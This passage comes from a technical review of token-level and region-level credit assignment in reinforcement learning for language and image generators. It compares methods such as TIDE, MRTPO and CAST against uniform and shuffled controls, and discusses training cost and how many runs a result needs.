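Neither control shows whether the weights pick out the right tokens or only the right part of the text. An experimenter could test this by averaging the weights at each relative position over many outputs and applying the resulting profile to every output. This test would be useful for GRAIL, whose weights peak at both ends of the reasoning.

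### Spreading a reward and placing it

Chan and colleagues compared Attention Based Credit with two other ways of distributing the same total reward. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer users' requests. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals, so the results partly reflect how fast each model learned.

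| Task | Single final reward | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, equal shares produced 86% as much gain as attention shares, so most of the improvement came from having a dense reward. On summaries, the three methods were nearly tied. On film reviews, equal shares did worse than a single final reward, while attention shares did much better than either, so density can't explain the gain there.

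PPO's discounting of late rewards may partly explain why equal shares help in one task and hurt in another. With discounting, equal shares give early tokens more credit than late ones, whereas a single final reward does the opposite. For example, in a 50-token text with a 5% discount per token, and before PPO's second network has learned to predict the reward, equal shares give the first token about 37% of the score as credit and token 40 about 17%. A single final reward gives them about 8% and 60%.

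In longer texts, a single final reward hardly reaches most of the tokens. The middle token of a 150-token text gets 2% of the score from a final reward and 13% from equal shares. This fits another of Chan and colleagues' experiments, in which they forced the reviews to be longer. Training with a single final reward became unstable and often failed, although the runs that succeeded did about as well as those on short reviews. Every dense reward stayed stable, including equal shares. (They did not search extensively for settings that might have rescued the final reward.)

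The gain on film reviews could come from rewarding the right words, or from giving rewards later in the text than equal shares would. Cao and colleagues observed that Attention Based Credit tends to put its rewards near the end. A training run that gave each position its average attention share would distinguish the two explanations, as would a run with shuffled shares, but the main comparisons include neither.

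The closest comparison is the variant that takes its uneven shares from the generator's attention instead of the reward model's. On film reviews, this variant did slightly better than equal shares and about as well as a single final reward, so the reward model's attention seems to add something. It is unclear how much of that comes from timing, because the two networks may also differ in where along the text they attend.

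In a separate evaluation of dialogue answers, a language model preferred those from the model trained with attention shares to those from the model trained with a single final reward 69% of the time. Equal shares also did well in dialogue, so much of that preference may not be due to attention.

### Controls for weights on tokens

Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, ran an unusually full set of controls. TIDE takes its credit weights from a model's output probabilities, not its activations. In correct solutions, it favors tokens where the model is uncertain and its predictions have moved away from those of a reference model:

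$$s_t=d_t\,\tilde H_t^{\,\kappa},\qquad w_t=L\,\frac{\exp(s_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the two sets of predictions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. $\tilde H_t$ is the model's entropy divided by its largest possible value. The setting $\kappa$ controls how strongly uncertainty affects the weights, and $\tau$ is 0.5. In wrong solutions, TIDE replaces $d_t$ with $1-d_t$, so the blame goes to uncertain tokens where the model stayed close to the reference. The weights average to one in every solution.

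The controls change only where the weights come from. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Math and tested it on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Source of the weights | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36 | 18 |
| Random, same variance | 36 | 18 |
| Position or length | 37 | 18 |
| Entropy alone | 39 | 20 |
| Hellinger distance alone | 40 | 21 |
| Extra weight for high-entropy tokens | 41 | 22 |
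| TIDE | 43 | 24 |

Random weights did no better than uniform ones, as in the FlowTracer experiments, and weights based on position or length hardly helped. So TIDE's seven-point gain over uniform weights seems to come from which tokens it favors. But plain GRPO scored only 22% on AIME 2024 in the same paper, so two thirds of TIDE's lead over GRPO came from other changes to training, which the uniform run shares. Dropping the penalty for drifting from the reference model is one likely cause.

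Zhang and colleagues also tested whether TIDE's signal identifies pivotal tokens. In correct solutions, they labeled a token pivotal if a strong model judged it so or if masking or resampling it changed the outcome. TIDE's signal separated pivotal tokens from others with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the Hellinger distance alone and 0.62 for an attention-based score. Changing the 5% of tokens that TIDE ranked highest lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, while changing a random 5% lowered it by 3.2.

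The labels based on masking may include tokens that carry information but weren't decisive choices. All the labels come from correct solutions, so they don't test whether TIDE assigns blame to the right tokens in incorrect solutions.

The size of the weights is also puzzling. The largest possible entropy for a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens is 11.9, so $\tilde H_t$ is small even when the model is quite uncertain. If the model gives two words equal probability, the entropy is 0.69, which becomes 0.058 when divided by 11.9. With $\kappa=1$ and a Hellinger distance of 0.2, that token gets only 2% more credit than one the model was certain about. If the real weights are this even in correct solutions, a random control of equal variance is almost the same as uniform credit there, and we can learn little from its tie with uniform credit. Most of the seven points would then have to come from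 wrong solutions, where the same token gets about 10% extra credit, or from a $\kappa$ well below 1.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* includes a shuffled control. Its method, MRTPO, is for training with several rewards at once. Each reward comes from a checker, and MRTPO has the model reread its own response twice, once with that checker's information in the prompt and once without. The more the next-token predictions change at token $t$, the larger its relevance $q_t$ to that reward. The credit weight is

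$$w_t=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average relevance over the response and $\beta$ is 0.5. Every token therefore keeps at least half of its uniform credit.

In one example, a model writes a database query that reads from a table called "telefone", which doesn't exist. The checker's information is the database's error message. Removing that message changes the predictions mostly at "telefone", so the penalty for the failed query falls mainly on that word.

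*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* compares MRTPO with GDPO, a version of GRPO that scales each reward separately but spreads it evenly across tokens. The table gives accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter coding model, averaged over six sets of database questions.

| Placement of the credit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Even (GDPO) | 71.55 |
| By relevance to each reward (MRTPO) | 73.15 |
| By relevance to all rewards together | 72.56 |
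| MRTPO's weights, shuffled within each response | 71.03 |

Shuffling the credit removed the whole gain. The shuffled run also did slightly worse than even credit on five of the six sets, as expected if random placement only adds noise. Accuracy varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.27 points for GDPO and 0.19 for MRTPO, so the 1.6-point gain is large for this setup, while the shuffled run's smaller drop below GDPO is less certain.

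MRTPO also has some independent evidence about placement. In a test on instruction following, the checker for each instruction reads a known part of the response. For example, if a user asks the model to finish with a certain phrase, the checker reads only that phrase. That phrase made up 4.4% of the tokens in one model's successful responses but got 39.6% of the relevance. Over all the satisfied instructions tested, the checked parts made up 10.1% of the tokens and got 27.6% of the relevance. The relevance scores pick out the checked parts clearly better than chance, though most of the relevance still falls elsewhere.

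Well-placed credit made the biggest difference when a reward depended on very few tokens. In a tool-use task, one reward checks only that the response has the required tags. After ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO and in 2% with GDPO. By the end of training, the two methods had similar accuracy (80.1% with MRTPO and 79.3% with GDPO on one set of questions). The model also learned to use the tags with GDPO's uniform credit, but more slowly.

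### Well-aimed credit that made training worse

MRTPO's result suggests that a method with well-placed credit should do better than its shuffled version. Singh and colleagues found a case where the opposite happened.

Their reward comes from sampled continuations. They cut each mathematics solution into six segments, sampled four continuations from each cut, and used the share that reached the right answer to estimate the chance of success. A segment's credit $w$ is the change in that chance. They added it to the GRPO advantage with a strength $\alpha$:

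$$c_t=A_g+\alpha\,w_t.$$

This is close to the ideal redistribution in the theory section, so it tests whether well-placed credit helps training, whatever its source.

Singh and colleagues compared the direction of the reward's update with a separate estimate of the best direction. They compared only the part of each update that reweighting whole solutions couldn't produce, because that is what credit for individual segments adds. The average cosine similarity was 0.84 in four tests where the two estimates shared no samples. It was 0.95 in other tests, where some samples overlapped, and fell to −0.01 there when they shuffled the credit within each solution.

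Credit may be placed slightly less accurately than these numbers suggest, because the comparison can't detect an error that both estimates share. Both assume that the chance of success before the first word is always 0.5. On a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the first segment therefore starts with a credit of about −0.4, whatever it contains. Over many samples this should mostly cancel out, as a baseline does, but it adds noise in a small batch.

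Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 32 steps at several strengths. GRPO alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points. The table gives the difference from GRPO.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Original credit (points) | Shuffled credit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | – |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | – |
| 1 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −6.5 | – |
| 3 | −6.4 | −2.0 |
| 4 | −10.5 | −3.8 |
| 5 | −12.4 | −2.2 |

With 14 training seeds at each setting, the original credit was equivalent to GRPO to within 3 points at low strength but did serious harm at high strength. The shuffled credit never differed clearly from GRPO, but it had only five seeds per setting, and its intervals include losses of 6 to 9 points.

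The most direct comparison is at a strength of 4, where the two versions share five seeds and the same scaling. The original credit did 7.4 points *worse* than its shuffled copy, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 11.1. (At a strength of 5, the gap was larger still, but the two runs scaled the credit differently.)

The credit's aim did not get worse during training. In two runs at high strength, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.96, while accuracy in one run fell from 25% to 12%. The model's entropy nearly tripled, and it drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as at low strength. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with optimizing the reward too hard. Shuffled credit pushes the model in a different direction each time, so large updates partly cancel, whereas well-aimed credit keeps pushing the same way and at high strength can outweigh the signal from the final answer.

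A method that loses to its shuffled version may therefore place credit well but apply it too strongly. An experimenter would need to try several strengths, or measure the placement separately, before concluding that the credit is in the wrong place.

Another of their runs shows how much harm consistently bad credit can do. Its reward was the logarithm of a token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training, similar in form to the implicit rewards in the theory section. The reward's average cosine similarity with the reference was also −0.01. But at a strength of only 0.5, it left accuracy 31 points below GRPO's, while shuffled credit at higher strengths lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The log-ratio reward probably did more harm because it reinforces tokens that training has already made more probable, which creates a feedback loop. The comparison is rough because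 this reward was tested with only three seeds and scaled differently.

### What good aim costs

Sampling four continuations at each cut accounted for 91% of all the tokens generated. In a second set of experiments with a lower learning rate, Singh and colleagues let each method generate the same number of tokens, enough for 584 updates with GRPO and 50 with the continuation reward. The continuation reward led by 1.5 points at an equal number of updates, so giving credit to the right parts did help a little. But at an equal number of generated tokens, it was 14.3 points behind in the first five runs and 14.9 behind in twelve new ones.

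Token counts are an imperfect measure of computing time, because generating continuations takes less time per token than training on them. The table therefore also compares the methods after equal training time, up to the point where the faster one used up its token budget.

| Source of the credit | Equal tokens (points) | Equal training time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
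| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Hidden states, change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Hidden states, as a baseline for the final score | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to rewards read from activations. In both, a simple linear model, refit throughout training, predicts success from the generator's own hidden states. One version gives each segment the change in predicted success, and the other subtracts the prediction from the final score. Neither needs extra generated text. The first version was 1.36 times as efficient as GRPO in a test of single updates, but no better than GRPO over a full training run with 24 seeds, where fitting the linear model added almost a quarter to the training time.

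With longer solutions and as much GPU time as GRPO needed for its whole budget, the continuation rewards came closer to GRPO. The version with four continuations was 3.3 points behind, while the version with one was behind by 1.1 points, a gap not statistically distinguishable from a tie.

These results limit how much improvement to expect from good credit on short problems, where GRPO's single score works reasonably well. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and the solutions at most 768 tokens. A single score is much noisier over 10,000 tokens, so dense credit could help more there, although sampling continuations would also take more compute.

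Extra training time is less of an objection to MRTPO and TIDE. A step of MRTPO takes 10–20% longer than a step of GDPO, but the 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with MRTPO passed GDPO's final accuracy after 60 of 100 steps. Even at 20% more per step, those 60 steps take about as long as 72 steps of GDPO. TIDE adds 3.6% to the training time.

### Credit for regions of an image

*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) includes a shuffled control for images. CAST splits a prompt such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" into separate facts, including the number of bicycles and the number of cows. A frozen vision-language model scores each fact. CAST then runs the same model on the prompt and image together, and maps each fact using the attention from the words that state it to the parts of the image.

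For patch $p$, the credit is

$$M_p=\sum_{k}A_k\,w_{k,p},$$

where $A_k$ is the advantage of the image on fact $k$ compared with others for the same prompt, and $w_{k,p}$ is that fact's attention map. CAST also limits the result to between −5 and 5.

Suppose an image has an advantage of +1 for its bicycles and −1 for its cows. Without maps, the two cancel and the generator learns nothing from the image. With the right maps, training encourages the bicycles and discourages the cows, and with the maps swapped, it does the reverse.

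Yu and Lu trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator, in five ways and tested the results on GenEval 2, which checks whether an image matches each fact in its prompt.

| Advantage | Map | GenEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| One per image | None | 84.54 ± 0.11 |
| One per image | Combined attention to all facts | 84.91 ± 0.16 |
| One per fact | None | 85.12 ± 0.14 |
| One per fact | Maps shuffled among facts | 85.00 ± 0.15 |
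| One per fact | Matching maps (CAST) | 85.95 ± 0.10 |

This is a strong control because the shuffled maps still mark real objects in the image and lose only the match between fact and region. The matched maps added 0.83 points on top of separate advantages, while the shuffled maps added nothing. Attention seems to find roughly the right regions here, even though it does poorly in many of the tests in earlier sections. One reason may be that CAST reads attention at the first layer of the language model, before the model mixes the image's vectors. CAST also gets the sign of the credit from the scores, so attention only determines where the credit goes.

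The main weakness is that each ± shows the variation between four sets of images from the same trained generator, not between training runs. The gap is much larger than this variation, but a second training run might have shifted any of these scores. The same vision-language model also provides both the training reward and the test score, so part of every gain could come from the generator learning to produce images that this model scores highly.

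*SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from SGA-Flow-GRPO, instead takes the locations from a specially trained reward model. The task is image editing, and one instruction might ask for a red skirt, a small dog and the removal of a person from a doorway. The reward model draws a box around each edited region and scores each region and the background. The method compares each region's score with the same region's scores in other attempts to get an advantage. It then mixes this with an advantage for the whole image and applies the result to the matching part of the generator's internal image.

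On the GEdit benchmark, the editing model OmniGen2 scored 6.42 before training, 6.99 after Flow-GRPO and 7.29 after SpatialFlow-GRPO. For a version of FLUX.2, the scores were 6.58, 6.73 and 6.80. On OmniGen2, the gap between the two methods was larger when an instruction asked for several edits at once, with 7.52 for Flow-GRPO and 8.11 for SpatialFlow-GRPO.

Both methods used the same reward model, so the comparison is fairer than most, but it doesn't isolate the effect of placement. SpatialFlow-GRPO also uses region scores that Flow-GRPO never gets, gives small regions more weight than their share of the area, and limits the size of updates by region instead of over the whole image. A similar change to the limit accounted for most of the speedup in SGA-Flow-GRPO. Shuffling the scores among an image's boxes and changing nothing else would show how much of the gain depends on location.

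### How many runs a control needs

Many of the reported gains from credit weights are only one or two points, which is often too small to establish with a few training runs. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With 24 pairs, they had an 86% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.8 points. With three pairs and the same variation, a difference would have to reach about 3 points to be statistically significant. In their work on choosing training problems, a gain that appeared with six seeds disappeared with eighteen new ones.

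The amount of variation depends on the test. MRTPO's accuracy varies less between seeds because it is an average over six sets of questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a larger model, Zhang and colleagues report 95% intervals of 3 to 4 points on either side of each AIME 2024 score, but give none for the runs with random and uniform weights.

Tuning can also favor the original placement. The controls for TIDE, MRTPO and CAST all come from the papers that proposed those methods. Zhang and colleagues chose TIDE's settings on AIME 2024, although the gain over uniform weights was nearly as large on the held-out AIME 2025. The learning rate can matter as much as the credit. When Singh and colleagues doubled it for GRPO, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B and fell by about 3 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A credit method that changes the size of the updates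 could gain or lose that much for the same reason, so the learning rate should be tuned as carefully for the uniform and shuffled runs as for the original.
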